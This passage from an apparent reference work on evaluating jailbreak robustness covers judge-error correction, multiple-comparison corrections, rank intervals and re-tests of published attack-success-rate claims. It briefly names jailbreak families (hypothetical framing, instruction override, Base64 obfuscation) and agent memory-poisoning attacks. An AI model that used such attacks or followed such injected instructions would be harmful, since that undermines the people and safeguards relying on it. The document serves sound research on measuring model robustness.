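A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and adjusts them by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two rates:

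estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabeled responses − judge's rate on labeled responses)

The evaluator chooses λ to minimize the variance, so a judge that adds little information gets little weight. The table compares the methods on the example, with intervals from the normal approximation.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts on all 600, uncorrected | 30% | 26.3% to 33.7% | 7.3 |
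| Human labels on 200, no judge | 25% | 19.0% to 31.0% | 12.0 |
| Correction for TPR and FPR | 25% | 17.3% to 32.7% | 15.3 |
| PPI | 25% | 18.8% to 31.2% | 12.5 |
| PPI++ | 25% | 20.3% to 29.7% | 9.4 |

The uncorrected interval is the shortest but excludes the best estimate of the true rate. The correction and plain PPI are both less precise than using only the human labels, because the 400 extra verdicts do not make up for the noise these methods add. Even with unlimited verdicts from a judge that is 90% accurate on both successes and failures, the correction is more precise than the human labels alone only for true rates between 17% and 83%, according to the formula of Lee and colleagues. Well-defended models usually fall below that range.

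Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that on large samples PPI is always more precise than the correction unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method beats PPI++ on yes-or-no outcomes. They tested this on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels and 1,000 random splits. Nominal 90% intervals from PPI++ had close to 90% coverage and were 27 to 30 points wide, while those from plain PPI were 35 to 44 points wide. Intervals from the correction had 100% coverage but were 76 to 96 points wide, which is most of the possible range from 0% to 100%. The judges were weak, with TPR − FPR between 0.14 and 0.46. By the simple formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

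The correction does have one advantage over PPI, which is that it requires only the judge's error rates to be the same in the labeled responses as in the rest, whereas PPI requires the true success rate to be the same. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% is calibrated on a sample that is half successes, where its average error is zero. If the true success rate in the test is 5%, the judge labels 14% of the responses as successes. PPI leaves the estimate at 14%, while the correction gives 5%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations. An evaluator who labels a random sample of the test responses avoids the problem and can use PPI++.

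### Why each model needs its own labels

Because labels are expensive, evaluators may want to estimate the error rates once and apply them to every model. For a comparison, this achieves very little. If both models get the same TPR and FPR, the FPR cancels in the subtraction and

corrected gap = measured gap / (TPR − FPR)

Applying the same correction to both models enlarges the gap and its standard error but does not change the gap's sign. In the example of Chouldechova and colleagues, it would increase the false gap from 14 points to 23.

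*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports judge errors that differed between models in real data, though the data were biology questions from MMLU-Pro, not a safety test. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as the judge, TPR − FPR was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval from 19 to 49 points.

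With separate labels for each model, the correction no longer gave a falsely narrow interval, but the new one, from −64 to 53 points, was too wide to show which model had the higher attack success rate. PPI++ got the sign right, but its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7 points in Gemma's favor, still missed the true gap. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, and the difference between the two values, as a warning sign. But in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, TPR − FPR is 0.60 for both models, so the difference is zero even though the judge's errors create a 14-point gap. Evaluators therefore need to compare the models' TPRs and FPRs separately.

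Separate labels also widen the interval for the gap. If PPI++ estimates each model's attack success rate with a standard error of 2.4 points, as in the example, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is 3.4 points. With 400 human-labeled responses, a test would then have 80% power only if the true gap were at least about 9.5 points.

### False positives over many attempts

When an attack counts as successful if any of k attempts succeeds, false positives accumulate by the same formula as real successes. If the model never complies and the judge's errors are independent, the expected measured success rate is 1 − (1 − FPR)ᵏ, where FPR is the judge's false positive rate per attempt. The table gives this rate in percent.

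| FPR per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 63 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 4.9 | 39 | 99 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |

If a judge's false positive rate were 0.1% on one model and 0.5% on another, and its errors were independent, the models' measured attack success rates would differ by about 30 points after 100 attempts per request, even if neither model ever complied. In practice, false positives probably accumulate more slowly, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on particular requests. False negatives matter less here, since an attack that works repeatedly gives the judge several chances to detect a success.

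A calibration sample of ordinary size cannot exclude such small error rates. If the judge makes no false positives on 100 failed responses, the rule of three excludes only FPRs above about 3%, and an FPR of 3% alone would produce a measured success rate of 95% within 100 attempts. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking the reported successes by hand instead. If the attack stops at the first reported success, this requires checking at most one response per behavior, though the evaluator has to resume the attack wherever a human rejects the judge's verdict.

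### What 100 labels per model can establish

Beyer and colleagues criticize automated judges but also present the case for them: language is too ambiguous for perfect rules, researchers keep refining their judges, and nothing else is practical at scale. The last point is hard to dispute. At one minute per response, one person would need about 44 working years to label the responses in their two-judge comparison.

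The evidence for improvement is more mixed. Bin Safi's worst results came from small judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but even without them, the highest measured compliance rate was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of responses. Comparing models also requires a judge whose errors are equal on every model, which greater accuracy doesn't guarantee. Human labels have limits too, since Bin Safi's annotators agreed on 85.0% of the doubly labeled responses in one set and 78.9% in the other. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from an unclear definition of success.

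Judges are worth using because they are affordable, but they still need to be checked. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense, and human labels overturned a significant result in the comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a model's true attack success rate is 20%, a random sample of 100 responses contains about 20 successes and 80 failures. Suppose the judge correctly flags 18 of the 20 successes and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 failures. The Wilson intervals are then 70% to 97% for the TPR and 2% to 12% for the FPR.

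Labeling 100 responses per model is enough to expose a judge that misses most successes or flags a third of refusals, but not to show that the judge treats two models alike. To detect a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10% with 80% power, humans would have to label about 435 responses to failed attacks from each model. With 100 labels per model, an evaluator can rule out most plausible judge errors as the explanation for a 30-point gap in attack success rate, but judge errors could account for all of a 5-point gap. The labels also apply only to the attack that produced the responses, because a new attack can change how a model writes and therefore how often the judge misclassifies its responses.

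## Ranking many models at once

Most tables of attack success rates list more than two models, and readers compare every row with every other. A table of m models has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 21 for seven models and 190 for twenty. At the 5% significance level, a test wrongly reports a difference for about 5% of the pairs that are equal. The table shows how these errors add up when all models are equally robust.

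| Models | Pairs | Average number of false differences | Chance of at least one | Extra behaviors needed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% | none |
| 7 | 21 | 1.05 | 44% | 1.9 times as many |
| 10 | 45 | 2.25 | 63% | 2.1 times as many |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 92% | 2.6 times as many |

If the 21 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference would be 66% instead of 44%. But the pairs share models, so false differences tend to come in groups, because a model with an unusually lucky result can appear to differ from several others. The last column shows the increase in behaviors needed to keep the power to detect a given gap at 80% under the simplest correction, Bonferroni's.

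### Seven models and 21 pairs

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, a preprint by Niloy and Rahaman dated November 2026, is a typical case. It tests seven open-weight models on 250 prompts each, with one sampled response per prompt, and uses a language model to judge the responses. There are 50 prompts from each of five attack families: direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, instruction override (such as a fake system command) and obfuscation (such as Base64 or pig Latin). The attacks succeed 155 times against Mistral-7B, 77 times against Llama-3.2-3B, 73 against Qwen2.5-7B, 65 against Gemma2-9B, 50 against Phi-4-14B, 46 against Llama-3.1-8B and 43 against Llama-3-8B.

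Niloy and Rahaman report that 14 of the 21 pairs differ significantly, without any correction for the number of tests. The p-values and corrections below are this reference's own arithmetic from the published rates. For Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B, the rates are 30.8% and 17.2%, the pooled rate is 24%, and the two-proportion test gives

z = 0.136 / √( 2 × 0.24 × 0.76 / 250 ) = 0.136 / 0.0382 = 3.56

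with a p-value of 0.0004. The same test on every pair reproduces the count of 14. The table lists the pairs from the smallest p-value to the largest, with the thresholds for the two procedures explained below.

| Order | Pair | Gap (points) | p-value | Holm threshold | False-discovery threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Mistral-7B and each other model | 31.2 to 44.8 | below 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0024 to 0.0031 | 0.0024 to 0.0143 |
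| 7 | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B | 13.6 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| 8 | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 0.0013 | 0.0036 | 0.0190 |
| 9 | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B | 12.0 | 0.0015 | 0.0038 | 0.0214 |
| 10 | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 0.0046 | 0.0042 | 0.0238 |
| 11 | Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-14B | 10.8 | 0.0055 | 0.0045 | 0.0262 |
| 12 | Gemma2-9B, Llama-3-8B | 8.8 | 0.0168 | 0.0050 | 0.0286 |
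| 13 | Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4-14B | 9.2 | 0.0169 | 0.0056 | 0.0310 |
| 14 | Gemma2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6 | 0.041 | 0.0063 | 0.0333 |
| 15 | Gemma2-9B, Phi-4-14B | 6.0 | 0.11 | 0.0071 | 0.0357 |
| 16–21 | The remaining pairs | 1.2 to 4.8 | 0.23 to 0.73 | 0.0083 to 0.05 | 0.0381 to 0.05 |

### Bonferroni and Holm

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false difference in the table. The Bonferroni correction keeps it below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For 21 pairs the threshold is 0.05/21 = 0.0024, and nine pairs pass: the six that involve Mistral-7B and the next three in the table.

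Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on the Bonferroni correction without loosening its control of false positives. His procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20, then 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In this study it stops at the tenth pair, where 0.0046 exceeds 0.05/12 = 0.0042. It therefore also leaves nine significant differences, six of which involve the weakest model.

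Even with rising thresholds, the probability of any false rejection is at most 5%. To see why, suppose that t of the 21 pairs are truly equal. With a probability of at least 95%, all t of their p-values exceed 0.05/t, by the same argument that justifies Bonferroni's correction. In that case, when the procedure first reaches one of these pairs, it has rejected at most the 21 − t pairs that differ. At least t pairs remain, so the threshold is no higher than 0.05/t, and the procedure stops without rejecting the equal pair. The proof holds for any dependence between the tests, which matters because the pairs share models. In an example with ten tests, Holm found that the probability of detecting both of two moderate effects rose from 44% with Bonferroni's correction to 57% with this procedure.

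Holm's thresholds also allow for combinations that cannot occur. If model A equals model B and B equals C, then A must equal C. After the first nine rejections above, at most seven of the remaining twelve pairs can be equal at once, for example if Llama-3.2-3B equals Qwen2.5-7B and the four models with lower rates equal one another. Juliet Shaffer's 1986 refinement uses this limit to raise the tenth threshold to 0.05/7 = 0.0071. The refinement also rejects equality for the tenth and eleventh pairs, for a total of 11 differences.

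Software often reports adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. For the tenth pair, Holm's adjusted value is 12 × 0.0046, or 0.055. Adjusted values never decrease down the list, so several pairs may share one. In Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine models' MMLU scores, all three nonsignificant gaps between neighbors have an adjusted p-value of 0.065. A permutation test needs enough resamples for the correction to work. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. Multiplying that by the 190 pairs among twenty models gives 0.19, so no pair could be significant.

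Niloy and Rahaman justify not correcting their p-values by calling their evaluation exploratory. That is reasonable if the p-values are used to choose comparisons for a later study. A reader who was interested in one pair before seeing any results doesn't need a correction either. But the count of "14 of 21" and any claim about the table's order summarize the whole table, so they do need one.

### The false discovery rate

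*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) argues that preventing every error is often unnecessarily strict. It proposes limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all significant ones (counted as zero if there are none). The procedure finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/21, then declares the pairs with the i smallest p-values different. Here the 14th p-value, 0.041, exceeds its threshold of 0.033, but the 13th, 0.0169, is below its threshold of 0.031, so 13 of the 14 differences remain significant.

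The original proof requires independent tests, but comparisons that share a model are not independent. A later version of the procedure, valid under any dependence, divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/21 = 3.65 and leaves 11 significant differences.

Which error rate to limit depends on how people will use the table. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their method for screening, where a follow-up study can rule out a few false leads. They consider familywise control important when a single false difference is likely to make the conclusion wrong, as when someone picks one treatment from those that beat the standard. A developer who picks one model as the most robust is in the same position and should use Holm's procedure. A red team that wants a list of weaknesses to investigate can accept some false entries.

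### Confidence sets for ranks

A confidence set for a model's rank shows where the model stands more directly than a list of significant pairs does, and it can be found by counting those pairs. If rank 1 goes to the model with the lowest true attack success rate, the best rank in a model's confidence set is one plus the number of models that are significantly more robust than it. The worst rank is the number of models in the table minus the number that are significantly less robust.

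Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, distinguish marginal from simultaneous intervals for models' ranks. A marginal interval contains one model's true rank with 95% probability, and suits a reader who cared about that model from the start. Simultaneous intervals contain all the true ranks with 95% probability, so they remain valid for a model the reader picked because of its result. For simultaneous intervals, the analyst applies Holm's procedure to all 42 one-sided hypotheses (two for each pair), which here confirms the same nine differences. For marginal intervals, the analyst applies Holm's procedure separately to each model's six comparisons, at 2.5% in each direction.

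| Model | Measured ASR | Rank, simultaneous 95% interval | Rank, marginal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 1 to 5 | 1 to 4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 1 to 6 | 1 to 5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 2 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 3 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 7 | 7 |

Only Mistral-7B has a definite rank. Any of the first four models could be the most robust, including Gemma2-9B, whose measured attack success rate is nine points above the lowest.

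Other methods replace Holm's thresholds with a single critical value for all pairs. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018), which ranks 61 Dutch hospitals, uses Tukey's procedure. This procedure is based on how far apart the highest and lowest estimates tend to fall when the true means are equal. For seven models, a gap must exceed 2.95 standard errors, compared with 3.04 for Bonferroni and 1.96 for a single test. Nine pairs pass this threshold too. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), a package for the statistical language R, obtains the critical value by simulation. It draws many sets of random errors with the same correlations as the models' results and records the largest standardized gap in each set. This accounts for shared prompts but requires results for every prompt.

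The plain bootstrap, which gives each model the range of ranks it takes across resamples, fails as a substitute for tests when models are tied, because it treats the observed gaps as the true ones. Well-defended models are likely to be tied or nearly tied. In simulations with ties, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found that bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on Holm's procedure.

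The number of models also limits claims about what makes a model robust. Niloy and Rahaman find a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and ASR, with a p-value of 0.12, and conclude that size does not predict robustness. With only seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 in absolute value to be significant. Larger models tended to have lower ASRs in this sample, but it is too small to confirm or rule out that trend.

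### Watching a leaderboard as results arrive

All these intervals assume that the evaluator fixes the number of prompts in advance and checks the results once. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated evaluations of six equally accurate models, with the results checked 200 times along the way. At least one rank interval was wrong in 30% to 51% of runs, even though the intervals had a nominal error rate of 5% and were corrected for the number of pairs. Stopping as soon as a ranking looks decisive makes this worse, because rankings often look decisive when an interval is wrong.

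Their alternative measures evidence by the capital of an imaginary gambler. For each ordered pair of models, the gambler starts with one unit and bets a fixed fraction of the capital that the first model will do better on the next item. If the first model is not better, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α, no matter how often anyone checks the results. For prompts drawn at random from a large population, a gambler who stakes half the capital multiplies it by 1.5 on each discordant prompt that favors the first model and by 0.5 on each that favors the second. Seven models have 42 ordered pairs, so a Bonferroni correction requires a capital of 42/0.05 = 840, which the gambler would reach if the first 17 discordant prompts all favored the first model.

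Khosravi and Huo average over several stakes and gain further power by testing whole orderings of the models. The method loses little precision if the evaluator checks the results only once, halfway through or later. It requires a fixed list of models, so it doesn't cover a leaderboard that adds each new release. The evaluator must also run a fixed set of prompts in random order. Niloy and Rahaman presented their prompts in a fixed order, which is harmless for a single analysis at the end but would invalidate this kind of monitoring.

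### Why the lowest measured rate is usually too low

A model can have the lowest measured rate because it is the most robust, because random error lowered its measurement, or both. Picking the lowest rate favors models with errors in that direction, so the chosen model's measured rate tends to be below its true rate, an effect called the winner's curse. If several models share a true rate and their measured rates have independent errors with standard error s, the lowest measured rate is below the true rate by an average of 0.56s for two models, 0.85s for three, 1.35s for seven and 1.87s for twenty.

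The three models with the lowest rates show how large this effect is. Phi-4-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B together have 139 successes in 750 responses, or 18.5%. If that were the true rate of all three, each measured rate would have a standard error of 2.5 points. The lowest would average about 16.5%, and the highest and lowest would differ by about 4.2 points on average. The lowest observed rate is 17.2% and the observed difference is 2.8 points, so chance alone easily explains the order of these three. Prompts that are easy or hard for all models move the rates together, which makes the expected difference somewhat smaller.

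An ordinary confidence interval does not account for choosing a model because it scored best. Among seven equally robust models with independent results, the 95% interval of the apparent best contains its true rate only about 84% of the time, and among twenty, only about 60%. The simplest remedy is to widen every model's interval so that, with 95% confidence, they all contain their true rates. For seven models, this means using a 99.3% interval for each, which widens the Wilson interval for Llama-3-8B from 13.0%–22.4% to 11.7%–24.5%.

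Whether a correction helps depends on the decision. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of randomized experiments, separate three quantities, here translated to attack rates:

- the difference between the chosen model's measured rate and its own true rate
- the difference between its measured rate and the true rate of the most robust model
- the regret, meaning how much higher the chosen model's true rate is than that of the most robust model

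Regret depends only on which model the developer chooses, so a developer who just wants to pick a model can take the lowest measured rate without correcting it. This rule had the lowest regret in the simulations. A developer who wants to announce the chosen model's rate needs an estimate without the selection bias. Cross-fitting chooses the winner on one part of the data, estimates its rate on the rest, then swaps the parts and averages the estimates. It removed the bias best when the candidates were similar. When one candidate was far ahead, the uncorrected estimate was best, because corrections add variance. Mistral-7B's position as the weakest model, for instance, has almost nothing to do with selection.

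*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a confidence interval that adapts to the amount of selection bias. It allows any dependence between candidates, so it suits models tested on the same prompts. If new prompts can be obtained, retesting the chosen model on them is simpler, and the new rate has no selection bias.

### One gap across five attack families

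The corrections above account for the number of comparisons but still treat the 250 prompts as independent. The gap between Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B passes even Bonferroni's correction. By attack family, it looks like this:

| Family | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| Role-play | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Hypothetical framing | 82% | 18% | 64 |
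| Instruction override | 6% | 2% | 4 |
| Obfuscation | 60% | 64% | −4 |

The attacks succeed 34 more times against Llama-3.2-3B than against Llama-3-8B, and hypothetical framing accounts for 32 of those extra successes. On the other 200 prompts, the attacks succeed 36 times against Llama-3.2-3B and 34 times against Llama-3-8B.

The five gaps average 13.6 points, with a standard deviation of 28.4. The standard error is 28.4/√5, or 12.7 points, so the t-test on cluster means gives t = 1.07 with 4 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.34. The 95% confidence interval runs from −22 to 49 points.

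The p-value of 0.0004 supports the claim that Llama-3.2-3B would again have the higher rate on new prompts from the same mixture of these five families. The p-value of 0.34 applies to attack families in general, including ones not in the study, and five families with such uneven gaps cannot establish a difference at that level. An unqualified statement that Llama-3-8B is more robust is closer to this second, general claim. The data do support a narrower claim that is more useful to a developer, which is that Llama-3.2-3B is much weaker against hypothetical framing. The counts there are 41 successes against 9, giving a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would remain significant after correction for all 105 combinations of model pair and attack family.

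Neuhof and Benjamini found that the unit of analysis also mattered in MMLU, using 15 models, 57 subjects and 100 prompt wordings. The models' ranks were clearly distinct when they treated each answer as a unit, but when they treated each subject as a unit, the intervals overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth.

If the t-test replaces the two-proportion test for all 21 pairs, the six gaps involving Mistral-7B have p-values from 0.003 to 0.03, and the other 15 are all above 0.2. After Holm's correction, none of the 21 is significant. Mistral-7B has the highest rate in every family, so these results should not be taken to mean that it may be as robust as the rest. Five families are too few for the t-test to detect the difference after correction for 21 comparisons.

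A developer might instead ask where a model would rank against one new attack family. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* uses the rank intervals within each existing family to build a prediction interval for that rank. With five families and a 5% error rate within each, the highest coverage the method can guarantee is about 62%. Llama-3-8B has the lowest or joint lowest attack success rate in three families, but under obfuscation only Mistral-7B has a higher rate.

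### A change of judge

Niloy and Rahaman first scored the responses with a rule-based judge, which counts a response as a success if it has at least 50 characters and contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The ASR under that judge was 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A two-proportion test on this 24-point gap gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which would remain significant after any correction for 21 pairs. The ASRs under the language-model judge were 17.2% and 18.4%, with a p-value of 0.73.

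Much of the gap arose because the judge's list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. At least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 102 recorded successes were such refusals. The length rule also counted as successes many confused attempts to decode an obfuscated request. Niloy and Rahaman withdrew any claim about the gap and now report the rule-based judge's results only for comparison, although their tests of defenses still rely on it.

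Which model ranks first also depends on the judge. Phi-4-14B has the lowest attack success rate under the rule-based judge, at 11.2%. Llama-3-8B has the lowest under the language-model judge, which labels each response as harmful, partial, refusal or confused. That result counts both harmful and partial responses as successes. If only harmful responses count, Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest rate, with one success in 250, and five differences between models remain significant after Holm's procedure, all involving Mistral-7B.

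Nobody has validated the language-model judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. About 91% of the counted successes are only partial, and Niloy and Rahaman decided to include partial responses after seeing the judge's results. The judge read only the first 500 characters of each response. It also graded its own responses, because the judge, Phi-4 14B, is one of the seven models compared.

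The tests also treat the models' results as independent, although every model received the same prompts. All seven models do worst on hypothetical framing and obfuscation, so their outcomes are probably positively correlated and paired tests would probably find more differences. The published totals are not detailed enough to confirm this. For the comparison of Gemma2-9B with Phi-4-14B, they are compatible with exact paired p-values from 0.00006 to about 0.19. Niloy and Rahaman offer the responses and verdicts on request, so other researchers could run the paired tests.

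## How published claims of greater robustness fare under testing

No known audit has collected published claims that one language model is more robust than another and tested whether the differences are statistically significant, so the share that would fail is unknown. The available evidence is one detailed re-test of an older comparison, a few audits of related matters, and whatever readers can calculate from published totals.

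### How often researchers report uncertainty

Beyer and colleagues write that safety evaluations "rarely" include uncertainty, an expert judgment they don't back with a count. The one exception they name is OpenAI's 2024 paper on o1. They re-test its claims and find that public data only partly support them.

The closest equivalent to an audit comes from Card and colleagues, who estimated that just under half of the reported improvements they examined in language research came from adequately powered comparisons. The share could be quite different in jailbreak research, because their work predates it and attack studies often report much larger gaps.

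*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) checked whether outsiders could rerun 31 safety benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024. The benchmarks cover jailbreaks, hallucination and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads). Two researchers independently tried to run the code, with a limit of four hours for setup and repairs. Only 39% of the repositories ran without modification. One cause was an update to OpenAI's Python library, which broke benchmarks that did not specify a version. Users who repair the code in different ways may get different results, so a gap between two models tested in separate papers could partly reflect the repairs. Chu and colleagues did not measure how much such repairs change attack success rates.

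They also found official public code for 87% of the benchmark papers but only 44% of 382 other papers on the same topics. Most new attacks and defenses appear in the second group, so outsiders often have no official code for repeating a comparison.

*Breaking the Assumptions* comes closer to re-testing published claims, but those claims are about defenses. The audit applied six published defenses to six open-weight models, using 100 jailbreak prompts written in ordinary language. A filter for statistically unusual text flagged none of 3,000 records. If the records were independent, the rule of three would put the filter's true detection rate below 0.1%. If they repeat the same 100 prompts, the limit is closer to 3%. Either way, the filter is useless against such prompts, because it was designed for machine-optimized strings, nearly 90% of which are highly unusual text. The audit therefore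 shows that a defense's published success may not carry over to another kind of attack, which is a separate question from whether a gap between two models exceeds chance.

### OpenAI's claim about o1

Beyer and colleagues re-tested models that developers have long since replaced, so their results are useful as a case history but not as evidence about current systems. OpenAI had claimed that o1 was better than existing leading models at refusing harmful requests and at avoiding needless refusals. The table adds the human labels to the two results given earlier. XSTest is the set of 250 harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop.

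| Test | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | Gap (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 8.6 | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT, human labels | 92% | 90% | 2 | 0.38 |
| XSTest | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 4.0 | 0.12 |

The claim requires both improvements, so the public data support it only if both tests are significant. The XSTest result is not significant, and the StrongREJECT result is significant only with the automated judge. The human labels in OpenAI's appendix raised Claude's rate of safe responses by 11.1 points and o1's by 4.5, so the judge's errors account for 6.6 points of the 8.6-point gap. If humans labeled all 313 responses from each model, the 95% interval for the remaining gap runs from −2.5 to 6.5 points.

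The re-test relies on counts that Beyer and colleagues estimated by measuring pixels in a chart. Their figures for o1 closely match a table in OpenAI's paper, but the paper apparently has no similar table for checking the Claude figures. The XSTest result is sensitive to small errors, since the p-value would be 0.03 if o1 had two more correct answers and Claude two fewer.

The tests are also unpaired, although both models received the same requests. With the human labels, o1 failed on about 25 StrongREJECT requests and Claude on about 31. An exact paired test on those counts would be significant only if Claude failed on every request that o1 failed on. The p-value would then be 0.03, and a single exception would raise it to 0.07.

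Beyer and colleagues say that OpenAI's findings as a whole remain sound, because the company also tested the models on larger internal datasets. The claim may therefore still be true, but their re-test shows that readers could not confirm it from the public results and had to rely on data that OpenAI had not released.

### A small sample of recent comparisons

The same calculations apply to newer claims. To avoid choosing convenient examples, this section compares the two models that a source's abstract or headline result singles out, provided the source gives both rates and the size of the test set. If the headline result is a range, the section compares the models at its two ends. Two benchmark reports from 2026 contain comparisons that qualify. The sample includes no system cards, the documents in which developers describe their own safety tests.

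The first report is the leaderboard by Timm and colleagues, who counted universal jailbreaks instead of behaviors. Their candidates were 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random and 500 designed with expert guidance. The main comparison is between xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The second comes from *MemForm*, in which Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) attack the long-term memory of AI agents, for example by planting false records of past tasks. An attack succeeds if the altered memory leads the agent to choose the attacker's preferred action. In the multiple-choice version of the test, the reported success rate, averaged over five kinds of attack, ranges from 35.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 84.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

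For contrast, the table also includes three smaller gaps that the rule did not select. They are the smallest gap between neighboring models in the multiple-choice results of Pan and colleagues, a change between two versions of Grok on biology requests, and the comparison by Kumarappan and Mujoo discussed earlier.

| Models | Rates | Gap (points) | Set size | Plain p-value | p-value, design effect 2 |
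|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chosen by the rule* | | | | | |
| Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro (random jailbreaks) | 6.3%, 1.8% | 4.5 | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0003 |
| Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro (expert-guided) | 77.0%, 46.2% | 30.8 | 500 | 10⁻²³ | 10⁻¹² |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.0%, 35.2% | 48.8 | up to 1,342 | below 10⁻⁵⁰ | below 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| *Added for contrast* | | | | | |
| GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6-Luna | 71.7%, 67.3% | 4.4 | up to 1,342 | 0.019 | 0.10 |
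| Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 (biology, expert-guided) | 2.0%, 0% | 2.0 | 500 | 0.0015 | 0.025 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0%, 0% | 1.0 | 500 | 0.025 | 0.11 |

The p-values come from unpaired tests. The last column gives each gap's number of standard errors divided by √2 to allow for clustering. For the averages in *MemForm*, the standard error combines the separate variances of the five kinds of attack.

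All three headline gaps are clearly significant, even with a design effect of 2. Two of the three smaller gaps are significant in a plain test but not with that design effect. The seven-model study in the previous section had the same pattern, with a clear gap for its weakest model and doubtful ones among the rest. The sample here is an illustration, not an estimate of how often published claims hold up, because it comes from only two reports and choosing headline comparisons favors large gaps.

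### How much clustering the gaps can withstand

A design effect of 2 is only a convention, and the true value could be much larger. Timm and colleagues built their jailbreaks from 67 techniques, 23 of which are core strategies that can convey the harmful request on their own. If the 1,000 random jailbreaks are spread evenly over these 23 strategies, each strategy appears in about 43 of them. A model that resists one strategy will tend to resist many of the 43 jailbreaks that use it.

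The 4.5-point gap remains significant up to a design effect of about 6.8. With clusters of 43, this corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.14, which related jailbreaks could plausibly exceed. The expert-guided gap remains significant up to a design effect of about 26, but the experts concentrated on a few effective techniques, which makes their 500 jailbreaks more alike. The two models rank in the same order in both searches. This is somewhat reassuring, but both searches drew on the same techniques, so the results do not show what would happen with new ones.

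The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. In the random search, Grok 4.5 had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even assuming the jailbreaks were independent, the 95% interval runs from 2.1 to 5.9 times.

A stricter check on the averages in *MemForm* is to treat the five kinds of attack as a sample and apply a t-test to the five gaps. Gemini 3.7 Flash has the higher rate in all five, by 24 to 70 points, with a p-value of 0.005. GLM-5.2's rate is 19 points lower than GPT-5.6-Luna's on one kind of attack and 23 points higher on another. Its overall disadvantage of 4.4 points has a p-value of about 0.56. This evidence does not show that either of these two models is more robust in general, although each is clearly weaker against a particular kind of attack.

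Pan and colleagues also ran a version in which agents answer in their own words. The six models ranked in the same order, including GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6-Luna, whose gap grew to 8.7 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than a true replication because both versions use the same scenarios and kinds of attack.

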